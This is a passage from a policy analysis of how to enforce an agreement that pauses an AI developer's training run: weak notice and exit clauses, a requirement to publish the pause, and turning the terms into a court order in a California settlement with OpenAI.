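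The weakest clauses are the notice and the exit condition, which matter most in a real CAL. CAISI lacks the NRC's legal power to back them up. If the developer decided on the tenth day that its new environment was good enough, it could restart the run that evening, tell CAISI afterwards, and pay nothing unless a court upheld the penalty. CAISI could ask Lutnick to threaten export controls, but those would restrict the developer's foreign sales without stopping the run.

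A clause requiring the developer to publish the pause would be the easiest to enforce, because the laws against deception cover a developer that announces a pause and secretly keeps training. The clause therefore makes an open restart more likely than a hidden one, and an open restart would at least warn everyone else.

The same terms would be much stronger in a court order. If Bonta and OpenAI settled California's suit on these terms, with his office replacing CAISI, and the judge accepted that the terms addressed the alleged violations, all six clauses would become part of such an order. OpenAI could no longer drop a clause by announcing a new policy, and a judge could punish a breach as contempt. The order would bind only OpenAI, so Anthropic and Google could continue their own training runs throughout the pause.
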